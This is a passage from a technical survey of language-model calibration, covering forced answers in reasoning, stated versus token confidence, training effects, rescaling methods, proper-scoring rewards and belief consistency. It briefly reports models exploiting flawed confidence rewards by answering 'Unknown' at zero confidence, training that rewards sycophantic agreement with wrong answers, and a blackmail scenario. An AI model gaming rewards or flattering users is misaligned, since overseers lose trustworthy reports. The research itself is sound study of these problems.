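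*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes this kind of reasoning as arguing for an answer the model has already settled on. In its example, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The model may weigh the options sensibly, and even mention that the car has to be there, yet give an answer that ignores this.

### Does forcing measure a belief or create one?

When a model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, the answer could reveal a belief it already has, or the demand to answer could produce one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing forced answers with fresh continuations from the same points. They gave competition maths problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and ended its reasoning every 512 tokens to ask for an answer, while the original chain of reasoning continued separately.

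The forced answer was correct at 379 points. The model kept it in all four new continuations from 348 of these points, and accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points on average. In ordinary reasoning, a correct forced answer was a good predictor of the model's final answer.

The researchers then inserted a sentence at 90 of the points, claiming that the model had made an error and naming a wrong answer.

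| At the 90 points | Answer forced at once | Answer after more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, without the inserted sentence | 100% (by selection) | 94.4% |
| Correct, after the inserted sentence | 32.2% | 93.6% |
| The wrong answer from the sentence | 64.4% | 5.0% |

The forced answers here show what the model would say with no chance to check the new claim. Under the operational definition of belief, they are therefore not evidence of a belief that guides the model's further reasoning. Forced answers alone would suggest a large change of mind, but the continuations show almost no change.

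The doubt that Zhou and colleagues inserted may have been unusually easy for the model to reject. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had little effect on models' final decisions. When the model itself generated sentences with the intended meaning at the same point, they had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Doubts that arise in a model's own reasoning may therefore last longer than the inserted one.

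Forcing an answer can also miss information the model has. In the smaller models trained on R1's outputs, Boppana and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose during the reasoning while the accuracy of forced answers stayed flat. They suggest that the forcing prompt is unlike text the model would produce itself. They also renormalised the probabilities over the four option letters, which can hide cases where the model gave those letters little total probability.

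Averages over many chains can also mislead, because accuracy among unfinished chains can fall even when their answers are getting better. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, forced-answer accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues separated this drop into two parts. The chains that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the average lost 16.8 points because chains that were more often correct finished and left the group.

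### Stated confidence after reasoning

Reasoning generally makes stated confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Each model gave an answer and chose one of ten confidence ranges. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main results, so one set may be a copying error.

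Higher accuracy does not explain all of the gain. On factual questions from NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (0.570 against 0.640). Its stated confidence was still better calibrated (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246) and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues tracked stated confidence through the reasoning by cutting each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and making the model give its answer and confidence. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the chain grew, though their accuracy changed little. The non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement. Adding "Wait" to make reasoning models reason longer did not reliably help.

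The researchers then edited finished chains to find out which parts mattered. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning shown to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part that assesses confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
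| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Exploring alternatives mattered much more than explicitly assessing confidence. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident, though its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Stated confidence therefore depends partly on how tentative the reasoning sounds. GPT-4.1 removed the phrases and the alternatives, so the reasoning in those tests was no longer entirely the model's own.

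Even after reasoning, models rarely state low confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B seldom chose a confidence range below 55%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. With ten responses sampled for each maths problem, fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered near the top of the scale even when the answers were wrong.

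This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be overconfident. The clustering also persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen3-8B for calibration as well as correct answers. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The clustering remained because reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values a model produces during training, and this model almost never produced low ones.

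Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. For each question, they sample 50 responses and set the target confidence for response i to

cᵢ = 0.5 × (share of the 50 responses that are correct) + 0.5 × zᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if that response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.6, which equals the success rate. The formula thus combines how often the model's chains succeed on the question with whether this particular chain succeeded.

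The table compares reinforcement learning with and without this extra stage, using the reward for accuracy and calibration described above.

| Qwen3-8B | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

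All the training questions were mathematical. The extra stage reduced ECE in other subjects too, but improved the ranking of right and wrong answers there by only 0.019.

High stated confidence also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer after further thought. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) gave GPT-4o 250 questions about logical fallacies. It stated a confidence of 100 for every answer, yet changed 18% of its answers when told to think again. GPT-4o is an older model that answered without a long chain of reasoning, so the 18% may not apply to current reasoning models. Researchers can make the same comparison for those models by recording the stated confidence partway through a chain and checking how often continuations keep the answer.

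## How training creates and damages calibration

A base model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. Its loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The losses over an answer sum to the negative logarithm of the answer's sequence probability. This loss penalises overconfidence without requiring the model to state its confidence.

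Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. Confidence here means the model's total probability for its favourite answer in all its wordings. The model could multiply the probability of each of those wordings by 0.6/0.7 and the probability of every other text by 0.4/0.3, so that the totals become 0.6 and 0.4. Its loss would rise by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 on the questions where the favourite is right and fall by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 on the others. On average it would fall:

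0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

For any accuracy a and confidence c, the part of the average loss that depends on c is

L(c) = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The slope of the loss with respect to confidence c is −a/c + (1 − a)/(1 − c), where a is accuracy. The slope is zero only when c = a, so the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy.

### From lower loss to calibrated answers

This calculation shows that a miscalibrated model could do better, but not that training will improve it. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a theory of when it will. Their theory concerns sampled confidence at temperature 1, and only one of its three steps has a complete proof.

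The proved step links calibration to a property called local loss optimality. Consider adjustments that change the log-odds of the model's favourite answer by an amount τ, which may depend on the model's confidence c:

new p(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c)) if text z gives the favourite answer, and p(z | x) otherwise

Moving a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 requires τ(0.7) = −0.44. A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this kind lowers its average loss. By the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. If confidence and accuracy differ at some level, a small adjustment at that level lowers the loss, as in the example. If they match at every level, any adjustment raises the loss. A more general version covers nearly calibrated models.

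Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that a base model ends up close to locally loss-optimal for every adjustment it could easily learn, since long training is unlikely to leave an easy improvement unused. Błasiok and colleagues had earlier proved that, roughly, minimising the loss over a family of networks leaves little to gain from adjustments that slightly smaller networks can express. This result partly supports the assumption but does not prove it for language models.

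The remaining step asks when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it can make "Paris" a less likely answer only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Let g be the probability that the finished answer will be the favourite, given the text so far. Working through the algebra, the adjustment multiplies each token's probability by

[1 + (e^τ − 1) × g after the token] / [1 + (e^τ − 1) × g before the token]

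Suppose the favourite answer is Paris, g is 0.7 before the first token, and τ = −0.44 as before.

| First token | g after the token | Change in the token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | × 0.86 |
| It's | 0.7 | × 1 |
| Rome | 0 | × 1.33 |

To make these changes, the model must compute its initial confidence of 0.7 and how each token would change it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities once these values of g are available. This makes the adjusted model easy to represent, but it doesn't prove that the model is easy to learn.

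Together, these steps lead to the prediction that a base model will be calibrated on questions for which it can estimate its own distribution of answers before it starts to write. A model that can estimate that it will answer "Paris" 70% of the time meets this condition whether or not Paris is correct, so researchers can test the condition without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also requires the questions to resemble those in the training data, so poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, would be consistent with it.

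### Testing the prediction

Simple questions should meet this condition, unlike long calculations. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The maths problems came from GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and they sampled 50 responses per question. They compared base and post-trained models in three response styles, for six configurations in total.

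| | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Chain of thought (maths only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The same base models were calibrated on maths when they had to answer immediately, so the subject was not the cause. With a chain of thought, a model usually can't predict its answer until it has done the working.

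The underconfidence comes partly from the test defining accuracy as whether the most common answer among the 50 responses is right. If a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its responses to every problem, and the wrong answers vary, the most common answer is almost always right. Confidence is then 0.6 and accuracy is nearly 1, although a single response would be right only 60% of the time.

Model size made little difference to calibration. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated when they answered directly, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found better calibration in larger models, but they measured token confidence on multiple-choice questions.

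In a more direct test, researchers trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers on GSM8K from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did not predict well, and the original model was not well calibrated, when the models used a chain of thought or when the smallest model answered in full sentences. The result fits the theory, but it comes from one model family and one dataset.

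The theory may also explain why the image classifiers that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues studied in 2017 were overconfident. Developers often keep training classifiers as long as accuracy improves, even after the loss on new images starts to rise, whereas developers of language models monitor the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

### What a reward changes

Post-training often replaces the prediction loss with a reward. As with the biased coin described earlier, a reward for correct answers is highest when the model always chooses the likelier option. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a group where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Answering A earns 0.2 more on average than answering B, however confident the model already is, so each update tends to increase its confidence in A.

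Many training runs penalize moving away from the starting model, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it. With a penalty of strength β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy raises the log-odds of A by the difference in expected reward divided by β. Here the difference is 0.2, so at β = 0.1 the log-odds rise by 2, and a well-calibrated probability of 0.60 becomes 0.92.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, claiming that without such a penalty, the best policy always puts all its probability on one correct response. This is too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. But the reward also does nothing to preserve the original spread of answers.

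Preference training raises a similar problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that the DPO loss depends only on how much the model has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's since training began. If every comparison favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as this relative increase grows, whatever the response's absolute probability.

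By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on example responses keeps the prediction loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on examples, and one trained with DPO after that fine-tuning. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training with rewards, but it does not imply that rewards must damage calibration.

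### Before and after reinforcement learning

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI documented that reinforcement learning from human feedback damaged the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as evidence that such training can hurt calibration even while accuracy improves. Many newer models instead learn from verifiable rewards, which software assigns by checking each answer to a maths or programming problem.

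Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems, with its reasoning mode off, and its mean token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five sets of competition-style maths problems. Overconfidence error is meant to count only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
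| Token confidence, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token confidence, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Whether calibration worsened depends on the measure and the readout. ECE fell for both readouts, which Ma and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. Their overconfidence error rose for token confidence but fell for stated confidence. AUROC fell for both, so the clearest damage was to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

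The token results also need caution. By the paper's formula, overconfidence error adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it can never exceed ECE, yet several published values do. Those values must come from different bins or a different denominator. The paper also describes token confidence as the product of a response's token probabilities. An average of 0.88 is implausibly high for that product over a long solution, which suggests the score was length-normalised, and a length-normalised score is not the probability that the answer is right.

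To compare training methods, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same data for 1,600 steps with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO, then tested it on seven sets of questions. When a question had a fixed list of class labels, they read token confidence from those labels. Otherwise, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and read token confidence from "Yes" and "No".

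| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper says that reinforcement learning and DPO degraded confidence, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell with both, which indicates better calibration. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much such training damages a calibrated model. It gives better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair existing damage. The training data covered the same seven tasks and included examples of judging answers, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

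For open questions, the fine-tuning used correct solutions the model had written itself. Training on GSM8K's human-written solutions cut the model's accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

The repaired confidence scores were also easier to use for deciding when to look up information. In one test, the software looked up documents for a trivia question only if the model's confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a look-up from 25% to 31% in the original model, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1. In the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the software looked up documents for 58% of the fine-tuned model's questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain that came from looking them up for every question.

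Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) found no collapse in calibration after rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident wording. ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). Two passes through the training data may have been too few, since the model often corrected the planted answers before training began.

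### Figures for current models

Few developers publish the results needed to show how much post-training harms their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such results in the nine recent reports they reviewed, and they cite the GPT-4 report as an exception that later releases did not follow. Outside researchers can measure token confidence in open models. The table shows figures from Xie and colleagues for five post-trained models before any repair.

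| Model | ECE, average over seven tasks | AUROC, average | ECE on GSM8K | ECE on TriviaQA without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.069 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.116 | 0.810 | 0.026 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.256 | 0.749 | 0.121 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.159 | 0.786 | 0.045 | 0.231 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.111 | 0.792 | 0.137 | 0.315 |

The GSM8K and TriviaQA columns use the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when it judges its own answer. GLM-4 had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four tasks with fixed labels, so a post-trained model can be well calibrated with one readout and poorly calibrated with another. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the figures may not apply to those.

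### Correcting confidence after training

The simplest way to correct a model's calibration is to rescale its confidence without changing the model. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the logits by a number τ, chosen to minimise the prediction loss on questions with known answers. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time, the log-odds have to fall from 2.94 to 1.39, so τ = 2.12.

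If the same model is right 95% of the time on another subject when its confidence is 0.95, this correction turns a calibrated 0.95 into an underconfident 0.80. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, see this as the main weakness of temperature scaling for general-purpose models, because a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. They instead adjust the model during fine-tuning, rewarding more evenly spread predictions while still requiring it to fit the correct answers. They reason that a model moving from overconfidence towards underconfidence should pass through a point where confidence matches accuracy. They report that their method works particularly well on unfamiliar subjects, but acknowledge that it could spread predictions too much if the model weren't also required to fit the correct answers.

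Isotonic regression is a more flexible way to rescale. It replaces each confidence score with an accuracy estimated from past answers, and a higher score can never receive a lower estimate. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of three confidence levels, and 60 are right at 0.80, 80 at 0.90 and 76 at 0.95. Accuracy is lower at 0.95 than at 0.90, so the method pools those two levels and corrects both to their combined accuracy, 0.78. It corrects 0.80 to 0.60.

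Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't add information about which answers are right. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.532 after reinforcement learning. Isotonic regression could make such scores well calibrated, but they would still barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within each question. With two options, it also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, but with more options it may not. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16, and those of another 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005. At τ = 2, the top probability falls to 0.38 in the first question and 0.46 in the second, so the second now has the higher confidence.

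Matrix scaling computes each option's corrected score from the scores of all the options, so it can change the model's answer. Sahoo fitted it on 200 MMLU questions and tested it on 800 others. It reduced ECE by 40% to 64% across three versions of Qwen3-8B and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from correcting the model's preference for particular answer letters.

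### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also change the reward, so that the model learns to state its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe. The model gives an answer and a confidence c and receives

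r = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E[r] = p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c = p and reduces the reward for any other c, so stating the true probability is optimal. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

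The reward for correctness and the Brier penalty both matter. With the penalty alone, a model that reports its true chance p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 when p is 0.6. It would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Doubling the penalty while keeping the reward for correctness changes the honest model's average to 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model would again score higher with that strategy on questions it would probably get wrong.

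Tan and colleagues checked whether models exploit such rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on questions that require combining several texts, after removing two of the texts at random.

| Reward | Expected reward if honest | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| y − (c − y)² | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| y − 2(c − y)² | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
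| −(c − y)² | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the calculation predicts, doubling the penalty did the most relative damage on hard questions. Models trained with rewards that can be exploited sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of difficult maths problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, while the single penalty lowered it by about two percentage points. The experiments used models with at most about 4 billion parameters.

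They also derived a general condition for rewards that make honesty optimal. Rewards that meet it can penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Models trained with rewards that penalised overconfidence more generally stated lower confidence relative to their accuracy, as intended.

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration still conflict during training. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its correct responses, making those responses more likely also raises its average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. They report that the Brier-type reward cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 32.8%, a drop of about two problems out of only 30. Across all five maths sets, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.5%, while the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.372 to 0.139 and AUROC rose from 0.532 to 0.753.

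Their own method rewards the solution tokens and the confidence tokens separately. As in CalibSFT, the confidence target combines whether the response was right with the share of the model's responses to the question that were right. The confidence reward is the negative of the distance between the stated number and this target. The method reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128.

Tan and colleagues object that this does not always make honesty optimal. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, and 70% of the model's responses to a question are right. The target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its response is right minimizes its average distance from the target by always stating 0.85, although its chance of being right is 0.70. If the distance were squared, the best choice would be the average target, 0.70. The low ECE in the experiments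 suggests that this flaw did limited harm there.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Benchmarks create the same incentives, and they influence how developers train their models. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores zero. A model selected for high scores should therefore always guess, which Kalai and colleagues argue encourages confident falsehoods.

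Their proposed alternative sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering is worthwhile if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

This rule is closely related to the Brier-type reward. Tan and colleagues show that averaging it over many thresholds, with the model answering only when its stated confidence exceeds the threshold, produces rewards that make honesty optimal. If the threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer with confidence c earns

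∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

These are the two values of y − (c − y)². Stating a confidence under this reward is therefore equivalent to deciding, for every possible threshold at once, whether to answer.

The threshold rule has limits as a benchmark score. It leads a model to abstain at the right times only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident but right 80% of the time will still answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of one point per question. A single score also combines knowledge and calibration, so a low score doesn't show which was poor. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer to report a calibration measure alongside accuracy, though they consider this compatible with the threshold rule.

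It is also hard to decide what counts as a good answer when the necessary information is missing. A model could say with full confidence that the question can't be answered, or offer its best guess with a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues leave open which of these a reward should encourage.

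## Whether the different readings reflect one belief

If a model has a degree of belief about something, its probability reports, choices and bets should all be consistent with a single probability. Suppose a model believes a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease. It should report a number near 30%, recommend a test if the instructions say to test anyone above 20%, and recommend against one if the cut-off is 50%. It should also accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, since that bet breaks even at 20%.

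This test relies on interpretationism, which Goldstein and Lederman (2025), quoted by Smolin and Wilder, describe as the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, having a belief consists in being predictable in this way.

A sceptic can accept all the predictions and still deny that the model believes anything. A medical risk calculator with a fixed cut-off produces perfectly consistent scores and recommendations, but few people would say it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that their results can't settle this dispute, and claim only that the concept of belief is useful for predicting what some models do.

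Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model instead. They propose four standards for an internal representation of truth. It should be accurate, coherent across related claims, and uniform across subjects, and it should help produce the model's output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

They doubt that bets reveal much about a model, because it can't receive the winnings and may not care about them. But they reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't track truth. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Learning to predict text could likewise lead a model to represent which claims are true.

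### One number behind sixteen responses

In Smolin and Wilder's formulas, a model's responses to different prompts depend on its degree of belief z but are otherwise independent. For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability of a "yes" is

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(z) is the log-odds ln(z/(1 − z)). The researchers fit αⱼ and βⱼ separately for each decision prompt. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, this happens at a belief of 20%. The model would say yes 16% of the time at a belief of 10%, and 94% of the time at 50%.

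When the prompt asks for a probability, the reported number varies around z:

a | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This distribution has mean z, and a larger φ means less variation. It ties z to the scale of probabilities.

These restrictions make it possible for the test to fail. If the formulas were flexible enough, a single number could encode any pattern of responses, because each pattern could be assigned its own value of z. Here a higher z can only make each "yes" more likely.

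The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average outcome. The researchers collected 16 responses for each case, and the table illustrates them using kidney disease.

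| Kind of response | Number | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Probability report | 3 | A number from 0 to 1, one of five ranges, or a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point otherwise |
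| Decision with costs | 4 | A missed case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a needless screening |

The researchers tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, at a sampling temperature of 1. The models wrote out their reasoning before every response. After fitting the formulas on some of the cases, the researchers inferred z for new cases from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability reports.

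For the most capable models, the concordance index was between 0.80 and 0.95. This index generalises AUROC to responses with more than two values, and 0.5 is chance. The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Less capable models scored much lower, and their choices had only a weak, noisy relationship with z. The analysis kept only cases in which all 16 responses had a readable format, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but nearly all cases for most other models.

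Smolin and Wilder checked whether one number was enough by refitting the model with two hidden numbers per case. Predictions barely improved in any of the 27 combinations of language model and domain. Replacing the straight-line formula with more flexible curves didn't help either.

The inferred belief also predicted kinds of decisions that the formulas had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted the formulas without one way of presenting a decision, one domain, or both, and then predicted the decisions they had left out. The AUROC stayed close to 1 for the best models. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy, so an observer would have to study those models' behaviour separately in each setting.

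### How much one stated probability captures

Inferring z from 15 or 16 responses is too expensive for everyday use. Smolin and Wilder therefore measured how much of the predictive performance remained when they inferred z from the stated probability alone:

share retained = (c from the stated probability − 0.5) / (c from all the other responses − 0.5)

Here c is the concordance index. If all the other responses gave a c of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be (0.87 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5), or about 93%. The share was over 90% for the best models. In weaker models, the stated probability captured less of the inferred belief, and the inferred belief predicted less of their behavior.

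Numbers can rank cases correctly and still be on the wrong scale. The threshold, bet and cost prompts were designed to expose this by presenting the same decision in different words. A threshold of 20%, a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1, and a rule that a missed case counts as four times as bad as a needless screening all make "yes" the right answer when the probability is above 20%.

The researchers used αⱼ and βⱼ to calculate the threshold each model actually applied. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones and differed little between framings. Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B followed the instructions less closely, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This isn't necessarily irrational, since risk aversion could explain it.

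When a weaker model declines a bet that its stated probability favours, its bets and stated probabilities may differ only in numerical scale. If it accepts the bet more often for patients to whom it gives higher probabilities, its bets and stated probabilities still rank the patients similarly.

### A belief that forms during reasoning

A model can reach different beliefs about the same case if it reasons differently. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five pieces of reasoning about the probability, without requiring a number at the end. They then sampled five probability reports after each piece.

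Within a case, answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. About half of the variance in answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning. The other half came from the model giving different numbers after the same reasoning.

A second experiment collected all 16 responses after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Responses predicted one another best when they followed the same reasoning, but they still had some predictive value when they followed different reasoning. Part of the belief therefore belongs to the trained model and part to the particular conversation, so two readouts from separate conversations can disagree because each conversation led to a different belief.

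The results of these experiments support the view that a capable model's stated probabilities and decisions reflect one belief. But all 16 responses are written text, so the results don't show that token confidence or agreement between samples measures the same belief.

### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between confidence and action. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared token, sampled or stated confidence with what the models did in a separate prompt.

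Their first experiment used bets on a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the market's probability. If a model believes that an event has probability p and the market price is m, it should bet on the event when p is above m and against it when p is below m. To maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should stake (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money when p is above m, which is a third for a fair coin with heads priced at 0.25. GPT-4o and both Gemini models chose the best bet on a coin in every version of the test, so they could do the calculation.

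The models did much worse on real forecasting questions, where they had to supply the probability themselves. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own elicited confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Yet each model's bets were consistent with one another, and pointed the same way under two different goals about 90% of the time.

A mistaken betting rule could produce this pattern even if the model's belief is stable. Suppose a model believes an event is 80% likely and the market price implies 90%. The model should bet against the event because, by its estimate, the event is overpriced. If it always bets on the more likely outcome, it will wrongly bet on the event. Seeing the market price could also change the model's estimate, but moving partway towards the price would shrink the best bet without reversing it.

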